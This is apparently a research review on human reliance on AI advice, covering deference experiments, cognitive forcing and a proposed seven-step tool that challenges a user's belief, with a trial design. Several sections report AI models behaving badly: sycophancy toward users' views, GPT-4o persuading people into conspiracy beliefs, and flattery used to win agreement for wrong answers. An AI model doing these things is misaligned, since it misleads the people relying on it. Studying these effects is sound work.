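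Deference to an AI can be hard to undo when the subject is unfamiliar. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people judge a model's answers when they know only that it is right "most of the time". In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. After giving a first answer, they could question GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose from about 55 percent to 71 percent, below the 75 percent they would have scored by always copying the model.

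Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more cautious. Talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the other participants. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. But their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, and their probabilities had slightly worse Brier scores.

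The break-even formula helps explain why. Someone who has adopted the model's answers is right about 75 percent of the time, so a further challenge improves her accuracy only if it is more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Hearing both sides made people doubt the model, but they weren't very accurate about when to doubt it.

In 72 cases, participants reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. Looking for contradictions may be less useful with newer models, whose errors could be more consistent.

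In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 (again right 75 percent of the time) and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have found support for some of the answer's claims and treated it as support for the conclusion.

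Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its work. The list didn't help. Freelancers who received it scored 73 percent, and the others scored 74 percent. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert, so better questions might have helped.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent too, but their scores varied much more, and the best two got 90 and 88 percent, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what we would expect if an AI's answer pulls both weak and strong researchers toward its own level of accuracy.

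Other experiments suggest that people give AI systems authority before they have any reason to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people stood to gain from being accurate. In Naito and Shirado's *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), over 40 percent of participants acted as if an AI could predict their choices, without any evidence that it could.

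### Holding out when the AI is right

People can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a good challenge, which was more common in the medical experiment. When the model was right and the participant was wrong, nearly two-thirds of participants still had a wrong answer at the end, while only about a tenth were misled when the model was wrong and they were right. This is the reverse of what the usual worry about overreliance would suggest, though some participants who stayed wrong may have missed which answer the analysis supported.

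In the symptom-checker experiment, people who kept their diagnosis after it was contradicted lost an average of only 0.36 points of confidence on a seven-point scale. This is better evidence of confirmation bias than the overall averages, because the ratings before and after concern the same diagnosis. If someone is 80 percent sure and consults the same 75-percent-accurate adviser, agreement should raise her confidence to 92 percent and contradiction should lower it to 57 percent. Contradiction should therefore change her confidence more than agreement does, but in the experiment it changed confidence less. However, a seven-point rating isn't a probability, and the people who kept their diagnosis may have been those who found the advice least convincing.

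Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a mock AI recommendation. Participants rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. If users decide how far to trust an AI by whether it agrees with them, they will learn least from it when they are wrong.

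How often people give way to an AI that disagrees with them seems to depend on how much they think they know about the subject. Recchia's participants knew almost nothing about Lojban and had heard that the model was usually right. The shop owner has run her shop for years, and a chatbot that suggests a checkout fault has never seen the shop, so she may be more likely to dismiss the suggestion than to accept it too easily.

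### AI devil's advocates

Users know that an AI devil's advocate is playing a role, just as they do with a human one, but the AI faces no social consequences for objecting constantly. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues added a devil's advocate built on a language model to groups that were making predictions about risk. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reports that this improved decisions "under the right conditions" and that groups examined the information more carefully. The task had checkable answers, so this is evidence about accuracy, but the improvement depended on the conditions. Current models are also much more capable than those of 2024.

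Han and Martelaro tested a more hostile agent on individuals. They asked 45 design students to redesign the website on which a city's residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems. After the students made a first draft, 15 simply reviewed their own work. Another 15 followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The last 15 used an agent built on GPT-4.1 that read their drafts and raised objections on behalf of particular groups in a deliberately adversarial tone. All 45 then revised their designs.

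| Average per student | Own review | Written steps | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| How far they reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

Students who worked with the agent edited significantly more ideas than those who reviewed their own work, but not significantly more than those given the written steps. Most of the benefit may have come from the questions rather than from having an opponent ask them. If the agent had an advantage, it was that it made objections concrete. When one student proposed merging duplicate reports automatically, the agent objected that residents might feel their effort had been wasted, and the student changed the design to add each person's name to the existing report.

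No one independent judged the finished designs, so we don't know whether the extra edits improved them. Some students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent, but Han and Martelaro warn that made-up objections are no substitute for asking real residents. Surviving an AI's criticism is weak evidence for an idea unless the AI would probably have found the flaw if there was one.

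Of the objections the students labeled, they marked about half as useful and about a quarter as not useful. The agent also let them move ideas they wanted no further criticism of into a protected area, and 11 of the 15 did so. Several protected their plan to use a chatbot or AI. Such a feature gives people a sense of control, but someone with a favorite theory would naturally protect that theory first. If the shop owner could tell her chatbot not to question her theory about the rival's prices, it could still challenge her other beliefs, but not the one that most needed it.

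### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think for themselves before they can accept its advice. A tool might make them commit to an answer first, wait for the advice, or answer a question about it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

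In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people received an AI's recommendation and explanation only on request or after a delay. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that this reduced overreliance but didn't improve performance compared with showing the same material immediately. Making people more reluctant to accept wrong advice may also make them reject some correct advice, which could explain both results.

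The cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance most in Buçinca's experiment were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Similarly, people in other studies gave lower ratings to an assistant that put accuracy ahead of agreement. People may also stop paying attention to interruptions. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some research has found that cognitive forcing increases uncritical reliance on automation, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

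Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's view is probably the easiest form of forcing, but it doesn't prevent deference. Participants in the medical, symptom-checker and Lojban experiments all did this, and many still deferred to the AI. Giving people more time may help. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study in which people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10.

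*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of question in an experiment with 214 people. Participants received five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, which is close to a key assumptions check. A second group had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

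The assumptions questions led to the least overreliance, significantly less than the what-if questions. However, neither kind differed significantly from having no questions, so the paper's claim that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" only means they did better than the what-if questions. Asking both kinds was no better than asking one. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is a reason not to choose between such features by asking users which they prefer.

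The experiment's raw and adjusted results also conflict. In the raw figures, people with the assumptions questions gave the most accurate feedback. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers report that these people's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. The adjusted analysis also treats the drafts with errors as easier to judge, although the raw figures show that they were harder. One possible explanation is that the analysis swapped right and wrong answers, in which case the adjusted result would favor the assumptions questions quite strongly. Until someone resolves this, the experiment only weakly supports them.

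### Talking people out of false beliefs, and into them

Most of the challenges described so far were a few sentences long, but a chatbot can also argue at length and respond to a person's particular reasons. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Some then discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to change their minds, while others talked with the model about an unrelated topic. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still present two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated more than 99 percent of them true.

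This is the strongest evidence that people don't always cling to a belief when an AI challenges it, even a belief that matters to them. But the researchers chose a setting in which almost everyone started out wrong. Because *p* was close to zero, nearly any change in belief was an improvement, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the same skill would affect someone whose suspicion was reasonable.

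Costello and colleagues tested that more directly in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). 2,724 Americans each talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. Participants also gave higher ratings to the version that promoted the conspiracy. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, but instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories.

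So the ability to persuade doesn't favor the truth by itself. A limit on what the model could say did favor the truth, but such a limit may conflict with persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

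An AI's accuracy only partly protects someone like the shop owner. Conspiracy theories usually depend on false claims, which a careful model would avoid, but many facts may support a wrong explanation for a fall in orders.

### Has anyone tested an AI-run technique on its users?

No published trial appears to have measured the accuracy of people's judgments after they used a language model to run ACH or any other complete SAT. The effect of such a tool on its users is therefore unknown, and the closest experiments each leave out something important.

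Kornowicz tested "evaluative AI", an idea that resembles Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), on 375 people in Germany. Miller proposed it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), where he argued that decision aids should stop recommending answers. Evaluative AI instead gives people evidence for and against whichever hypotheses they want to examine and leaves the conclusion to them. Each participant saw 20 facts about each of four real people, such as their age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

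| What participants received | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| The AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but evaluative AI had the worst average, and its users took significantly longer than people without help. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95 percent confidence interval for its effect on the score of about 0.01 better than no help to 0.07 worse, so a substantial benefit in this task is unlikely.

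About 37 percent of the people who could request evidence did not look at both sides for all four estimates. When they described how they decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the facts, compared with 3.1 among those who worked alone. They may have examined the evidence less because it was sorted for them.

The experiment was a hard test of the idea, though. The AI was a simple statistical model, and 44 percent of the people who worked alone did better than it. It also gave participants no new information, because they could already see all 20 facts and it only sorted them into those for and against. A language model that ran ACH could suggest a cause that the user had missed or point her to the payment log, but the experiment didn't test either of these steps.

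An earlier test was more favorable. *From Evidence to Decision* (Le et al., 2024) compared an evaluative design with one that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. According to Kornowicz, participants classified houses as low, medium or high in price, and the evaluative design led to better decisions without taking longer. But no participants worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI help was better than none.

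The best test of accuracy comes from forecasting, though the technique tested there was looser. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people forecast real events with help from a chatbot. One version had instructions to follow the practices of very good forecasters, and another had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both made people roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group that used a weaker model offering no forecasts. This shows that an AI can improve human judgment on questions with real outcomes, but it also suggests that good method was not the main reason, since the chatbot with bad instructions helped nearly as much.

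### How crime analysts use an AI's suggestions

The people in most of these experiments worked on unfamiliar problems for about an hour, whereas professionals have their own habits and sources. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency who work out which sexual offenses by strangers were committed by the same person. The analysts tried a new tool on real cases in 16 sessions, most of them 75 minutes to two hours long.

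The tool, which is not a language model, compares one crime with others in a database and lists the 20 most likely matches. For each match, it gives a probability and shows how much features such as the distance between the crimes affect it. Analysts can also open a matrix that shows which of the offender's behaviors the crimes have in common. The matrix contains no AI predictions and resembles the tables analysts already make by hand, so they can use it to check the ranking.

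In 12 of the 16 sessions, the analyst opened the matrix at least ten times, nearly always to compare a single crime with the original one. The part of the main screen the analysts looked at most was each case's reference number, rather than a probability. They used the number to look up the crime in other databases. They also noticed that one of the tool's charts showed incorrect data, an error the researchers had missed.

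This is close to what a designer would want, with analysts using the AI to decide where to look and then forming their own view. But one analyst opened the matrix only once in each of the last two sessions, for less than 20 seconds each time. The researchers made sure that every list contained at least one crime that really was linked, but they did not report how often the analysts found it. The six volunteers also knew that researchers were tracking their eyes, so they may have been more careful than usual.

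## Designing and testing an AI tool that challenges its user

Nobody has published a trial of a complete AI-run technique on its users, so a designer has to assemble one from parts that researchers have studied separately. The design below has seven steps. A step has direct support if an experiment compared doing it with not doing it, and inferred support if an experiment only found a problem the step should prevent. Even direct support for every step wouldn't show that the steps work together.

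The fall in the shop owner's orders can serve as the test case. She has four pieces of evidence: an angry email about prices, a one-star review about prices, a rise in failed payments, and steady traffic to her site. All the figures in her case are invented.

### Steps 1 and 2: two separate opinions

In step 1, the owner records her explanations and a probability for each before the model produces anything. She gives 80 percent to her rival's prices, 20 to a checkout fault and 15 to the post-holiday lull. She also names the email as the evidence that persuaded her most.

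This step is included because an AI's estimate influences whoever sees it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave an AI's estimate about half the weight in their final assessments, and that it influenced them more under time pressure. An earlier record of her own view lets the owner compare it with the AI's estimate, but that benefit is inferred.

The closest direct test is less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's analysis of a medical case either before or after giving their own. Physicians who saw it first averaged 85 percent and the others 82, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored about 9 percentage points higher.

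Committing to an answer might also make people less willing to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching, even after the researchers adjusted for who was right. Step 1 may therefore do little for accuracy. It is still necessary, because without it neither the owner nor a researcher can tell whether she changed her mind.

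In step 2, a fresh instance of the model lists possible causes and their base rates without seeing what she wrote. The physicians' trial directly supports hiding her view. Its model was told to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But when those answers were in the conversation, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when they weren't. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it covered only 58 cases, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

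Other ways of getting an independent opinion seem worse. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that an intervention inside a model made it less sycophantic but also less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Choosing a more capable model may not help, since *Intelligence Without Integrity* found that the most accurate models were often the most easily swayed.

The software should also turn the owner's request into a neutral question, such as "What could explain a 20 percent fall in orders in February?" *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic toward statements than toward questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. A fresh instance has another advantage, because in the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' belief updates moved further from Bayes' rule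 as the interaction went on.

The tool can get base rates the way *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting system, does, by asking a model for starting probabilities in a request that contains no evidence about the case. Here the model gives 30 percent to the rival's prices, 15 percent to a checkout fault and 55 percent to a lull. If the shop has sales records for past Februaries, the software should use those instead. The idea that supplying base rates would help is an inference from how rarely people using ACH thought of them.

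The owner can still bias the analysis through the files she chooses to upload. Someone who suspects her rival will attach the email and forget the payment log, so the tool should connect directly to the shop's records where it can. The list of causes should also include "something else", an option this example leaves out to keep the arithmetic short.

### Steps 3 to 5: from evidence to percentages

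In step 3, the model estimates how probable each item of evidence would be if each cause were the true one. These estimates replace ACH's vague rating of "consistency". How the model is asked affects its estimates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that asks about each hypothesis in a separate request. Asking for the likelihood ratio in one request performed worse throughout and produced exaggerated values that often favored the wrong hypothesis.

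That directly supports using separate requests. Support for using percentages is only inferred, because the model in that system rated how typical the evidence was from 0 to 10. *LEAP* uses verbal labels of support, which software converts to numbers. It may be easier to choose a label consistently than to choose between 35 and 40 percent, but someone still has to decide what number each label stands for.

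| | Rival's prices | Checkout fault | Post-holiday lull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| Angry email about prices | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| One-star review about prices | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| More failed payments | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Steady visits | 40% | 80% | 10% |

The base rates add up to 100 percent. The other rows don't have to, because each cell answers a separate question.

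In step 4, the tool groups items that share a source. The email and the review have the same order number, so one customer wrote both. A customer angry enough to email about prices is about equally likely to post a review too, whatever caused the overall fall in orders. The review therefore adds almost no evidence about the cause, and the tool counts the pair once, using the email's row.

Support for grouping the evidence is inferred from research on the errors it is meant to correct. People using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) counted perfectly correlated clues separately. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite research in which people gained confidence from opinions that repeated one another but discounted independent opinions that conflicted. Nobody seems to have tested whether grouping the evidence corrects these errors.

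Vink and colleagues illustrate grouping in a demonstration of GroundWork, their system for comparing arguments. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients and finds 16 items in favor and 4 against. Coloring the items by source shows that 12 of the 16 come from four studies in mice, while a trial in people found no added benefit. The four studies are separate sources, so a tool shouldn't merge them the way it merges the owner's email and review. But they share a weakness, because mice may respond differently from people, and a useful display would also show that.

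In step 5, ordinary software combines the numbers by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each cause's base rate by the probabilities of the complaint, the failed payments and the steady visits:

Rival's prices: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.0048

Checkout fault: 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.0216

Post-holiday lull: 0.55 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0011

Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives 17 percent for the rival's prices, 79 percent for a checkout fault and 4 percent for a lull. Counting the review as separate evidence would have raised the figure for the rival's prices to 30 percent.

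The owner's figures total 115 percent, so the software adjusts them to 75, 15 and 10 to make them total 100. It doesn't start its calculation from these figures because she had already read the email when she wrote them down, so the email would be counted twice.

Having software do the arithmetic is easy to justify, and coherentization reduced error in the tribe experiment. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) divides the work similarly in an animal guessing game. The model judges whether each animal fits all the answers so far, and software rescales the scores. The system also discards any animal that scores below 0.2, but a tool for real decisions should keep weak explanations on the list because later evidence may support them.

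The software also has to handle probabilities of zero. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports people's and models' estimates of how probable a piece of evidence was if someone was a pilot and if that person was a flight attendant. GPT-4o and a Claude model gave a probability of zero for flight attendants in over 90 percent of cases, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. About a quarter of the people did the same. If the model put a zero in the owner's table, the probability of that cause would stay at zero whatever she found out later. A simple precaution, again inferred, is to replace any zero with 1 percent and flag the cell for review.

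### Steps 6 and 7: the challenge and the reply

In step 6, the owner sees the few items that best distinguish between the causes, where the two analyses differ, and what would change the answer. The software finds what would change the answer by leaving out one source of evidence at a time.

| Evidence left out | Rival's prices | Checkout fault | Post-holiday lull |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 79% | 4% |
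| The customer's complaint | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| More failed payments | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| Steady visits | 24% | 54% | 22% |

Only the failed payments change which cause ranks first, and the owner didn't mention them in step 1. They are therefore the main point of disagreement and the most useful thing to check.

The physicians' trial is direct evidence for showing people a comparison of the two analyses, but not for any single part of that comparison. After the physicians had answered, the model summarized where its analysis agreed and disagreed with theirs and criticized both. The physicians' average score rose from 75 percent on their first answers to 82 percent, though some of that gain may have come from having a second try. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The model left out the comparison in a tenth of cases, which is a good reason to have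 software assemble it.

Showing more than one possible answer may not be enough to make people critical. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), "top-2 assistance" raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could be due to chance. The "what would change the answer" line is meant to help users catch the AI's wrong answers, but that benefit is inferred.

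In step 7, the owner revises her probabilities and writes down her reason. The form should include the option "the evidence doesn't decide". In the first two studies of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people without AI suspended judgment at rates of 0.36 and 0.44, but merely being able to consult an AI nearly eliminated this. Nobody has shown that a visible option makes people willing to suspend judgment again, so its benefit is inferred. The benefit of the written reason is also inferred, but the reason at least leaves a record that a colleague can question.

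Suppose the owner finds that 2 percent of payments fail in a normal month and that 9 percent failed in February. She moves to 35 percent for the rival's prices, 55 for a checkout fault and 10 for a lull, and writes, "Failures are far above normal, but I still think some people left over price." She hasn't adopted the tool's 79 percent, and she doesn't have to. All the work in steps 2 to 6 could reach her as one sentence above the form:

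"You favor your rival's prices as the explanation, but a separate analysis found a checkout fault more likely, mainly because failed payments rose. How many payments fail in a normal month?"

### Choices still in dispute

The tool shows that sentence instead of the 15-cell table behind it, which isn't obviously the right choice. In the experiment, filling in a matrix themselves helped analysts judge which clues mattered, but reading one that a model has completed may have a different effect. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found a drawback to showing people more of an AI's reasoning. Here, the owner might overlook something that isn't in any file, such as a large customer's retirement in January.

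Professionals also have reasons to want the details. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by an American policy group and an Australian partner, relays practitioners' warning against AI that filters out all but the most relevant material, because analysts build expertise by reading things that turn out to be only loosely related. A consultant who tried GroundWork similarly described sorting through documents as "my way of learning to understand" them. The short challenge, with the table one click away, seems the better default for a shop owner who has only an afternoon. An analyst who will follow a subject for years might do better to fill in the table's cells before seeing the model's version.

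It is also unclear whether the tool should name a favored explanation or only ask questions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts systems that "recommend and defend" an answer with evaluative AI, which leaves the conclusion to the user. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared the two approaches by asking 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, some could only explore the evidence, and some had no AI.

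Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who only explored the evidence took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received a plain recommendation. Recommendations also made people accept a theme on less evidence, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias. That may be too harsh, because people without AI seem to have been too reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations may have moved them closer to a neutral standard. But the direction of the shift was luck, and a recommendation could equally push people away from that standard.

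One study gives some reason to show the best evidence for the owner's theory next to the best evidence against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about unfamiliar technologies. Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent to 57.6 among people who read two AI models arguing opposite sides. Accuracy barely changed, from 51.3 percent to 48.8, among people who questioned one model that argued for an assigned answer. The two groups started from different levels, and with fewer than 100 people in each, the gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

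The sentence above names the cause that the separate analysis favors, because hiding a disagreement would defeat the purpose. But the tool doesn't show her the 79 percent until she has revised. This should reduce anchoring, though nobody has tested it in this setting.

A tool that challenges every answer has to object even when it agrees with the user. In the earlier two-answer example, 60 of 100 users are right and a model is independently right 75 percent of the time, so it agrees with 45 users who are right and 10 who are wrong. If it objected to those 55 answers too, it would mostly be challenging right ones. Those objections would also be insincere, because the tool would be arguing against its own analysis. Han and Martelaro cite research in which people assigned to be devil's advocates struggled to argue points they didn't believe, and their objections could be superficial.

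If the tool challenges users only when its analysis differs from theirs, they will learn to take its silence as approval. The owner and the model could both identify the rival's prices as the leading cause because neither had the payment log. So the tool should always show what would change the answer, but object only when the leading causes or the probabilities differ substantially.

The last difficulty is that people may stop using a tool that challenges them. In other experiments, users gave lower ratings to an assistant that put accuracy ahead of agreement. The physicians' responses were more encouraging. At least 95 percent in each group said they enjoyed the tool and would use it in their daily work. However, they had volunteered for a study of AI, and in one group the model often repeated their own diagnoses.

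Praising users would be a risky way to keep them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success. A flattering tool might therefore be more popular but also more persuasive when it is wrong.

A visible track record would be a better way to earn trust. When Jones and colleagues told people the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so people didn't detect that the second assistant was always wrong. A month after an analysis, the owner's tool could prompt her to enter the actual cause, then show how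 often her first answers, her revised answers and its own analysis have been right. It could also challenge only decisions that would be hard to reverse, and skip routine ones such as ordering packaging.

### How existing designs compare

*EVIDENCELENS* (Gu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for checking a model's answers to questions about company finances. The prototype splits an answer into separate claims and builds a matrix with a row for each claim and a column for each passage, table cell or part of a chart that might support it. In one example, the answer is that a company's profit margin improved mainly through efficiency and that one-off items didn't matter much. The matrix shows good support for the improvement itself, but a table, a spike in a chart and a footnote about the sale of an asset contradict the claim about one-off items.

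EvidenceLens then ranks the claims by how urgently someone should check them. The gap between the model's confidence and the support for the claim makes up half of the score, and whether anything contradicts the claim makes up another 30 percent. The remaining 20 percent covers reliance on one type of source and explanations with weak support. A claim with confidence of 0.9, support of 0.5 and one contradiction would score at least 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5.

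EvidenceLens checks the model's answer, whereas the seven-step tool checks the user's belief. EvidenceLens measures support largely by how closely a source's wording and numbers match the claim, not by how much more probable the source is under one explanation than another. The owner's theory about prices could therefore pass, because a real email supports it. The seven-step tool would still benefit from comparing confidence with support, as EvidenceLens does. It would then flag the owner's belief if he were 80 percent confident in it on the basis of one customer's complaint.

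| Design | What it compares | Who or what combines the evidence | Test with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvidenceLens | A model's claims and their sources | Fixed formula | None |
| GroundWork | Rival claims and the evidence for and against them | Language model, with the user able to override its ratings | Guided demonstrations for four professionals |
| Physicians' assistant | A physician's diagnoses and a model's | Language model | Randomized trial with 70 physicians |
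| Seven-step tool | A user's probabilities and a separate analysis | Bayes' rule, run by software | None |

GroundWork comes closest to step 6. It lists first the evidence that best distinguishes between rival claims, lets users set an item aside, and marks older summaries as out of date when the evidence changes. In a demonstration about rare-earth magnets, its most useful result was that the evidence hardly distinguished between the two forecasts. But a language model rewrites the conclusion after each change, so users can't recalculate it as they could with the owner's table.

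### A trial of the tool

The trial needs four randomly assigned groups. The first has no tool, and the second uses an ordinary chatbot. The third sees only the model's answer, the cause favored by steps 2 to 5, without the reasons. The fourth uses the full structured tool. All three AI groups should use the same underlying model, or a difference between models could be mistaken for a benefit of structure.

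| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot and no tool | Whether the AI help people already have improves their judgment |
| Model's answer alone and no tool | The value of knowing what the model concluded |
| Structured tool and model's answer alone | What the evidence, the challenge and the written reason add to that conclusion |
| Structured tool and ordinary chatbot | Whether switching from a chatbot is worthwhile, but not which step is responsible |

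The third comparison matters most for the design. If the two groups do equally well, the matrix and the challenge add nothing to a one-line answer. The researchers should also score the probabilities the model gives on its own. In the physicians' trial, the model alone scored just under 90 percent, and physicians working with it did no better. A tool with that result might still help people understand a decision they are responsible for, but they could get the same accuracy by copying the model.

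Every participant, including those in the group with no tool, should receive the same files, record probabilities at the start and answer again at the end. Waiting times should also match across groups. *Revealing AI Reasoning* matched them by showing some participants a loading animation for as long as others spent watching the AI's brief reasoning appear. A fifth group could answer the tool's questions on paper, which would show whether the benefit comes from the AI or from the questions.

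If the structured tool helps, later trials can remove one feature at a time. Gu and colleagues propose this for EvidenceLens, where different groups would see the answer alone, the answer with citations, a list of claims without the matrix, or the full tool. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) shows one way to test step 7. One group of students had to accept or reject each of eight AI writing suggestions and give a written reason, while another only had to accept or reject them.

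### Tasks and starting beliefs

The tasks must have known answers that the model couldn't have seen in training. One solution is to invent shops, using a program that picks the true cause of a fall in orders and then generates matching emails, payment logs and visitor counts. Participants shouldn't receive a list of causes, because thinking of the right one is part of the job, and the tribe experiment left that part out. Some tasks should come from real events, such as forecasting questions that will soon have answers, because invented evidence may be tidier than a real owner's records. The model must get some tasks wrong, or the trial can't detect overreliance.

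About half of the participants should start with the right belief and half with the wrong one. Carro and colleagues balanced their groups roughly this way, using participants' existing beliefs. Random assignment would be better, because people who start out right may know more. Researchers could randomly assign each participant to read either a misleading email or the payment log first, then check that this changes the first answer.

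They should report results for the two halves separately, because a tool that helps in the trial could still lower accuracy in a profession where most first answers are right. Professionals should therefore take part as well. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Of these, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

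### What to measure

Accuracy should be scored on all three probabilities. The Brier score can do this by adding up their squared errors, which makes 2 the worst possible score. The owner moved from 75, 15 and 10 percent to 35, 55 and 10. If the checkout was at fault, her score improved from about 1.3 to 0.3. If her rival's prices were to blame, it worsened from about 0.1 to 0.7, even though she followed the procedure equally well in both cases.

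An average score can't show whether people followed the AI at the right times. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions by whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice were right. Two rates matter most:

- Correct AI reliance is the share of people who switched to the AI's answer among those who were wrong when it was right.
- Correct self-reliance is the share of people who kept their answer among those who were right when the AI was wrong.

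Someone who always copies the AI scores 100 percent on the first rate and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it gets the reverse. Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the person. With three or more possible causes, the researchers also need to count people who switch from one wrong answer to another.

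Measuring calibration requires many answers from each group, and the trial should check it separately for confident answers, since people act on those. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who read debates were right in 61 percent of all their judgments and in 75 percent of those they made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Confidence was therefore a useful sign of accuracy in these experiments, though the most confident people were still overconfident.

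Coherence is the easiest outcome to measure badly, because the structured tool makes every set of probabilities add up to 100 percent. Its users would score better on coherence even if they had learned nothing. The researchers should use the numbers people type, before the software corrects them.

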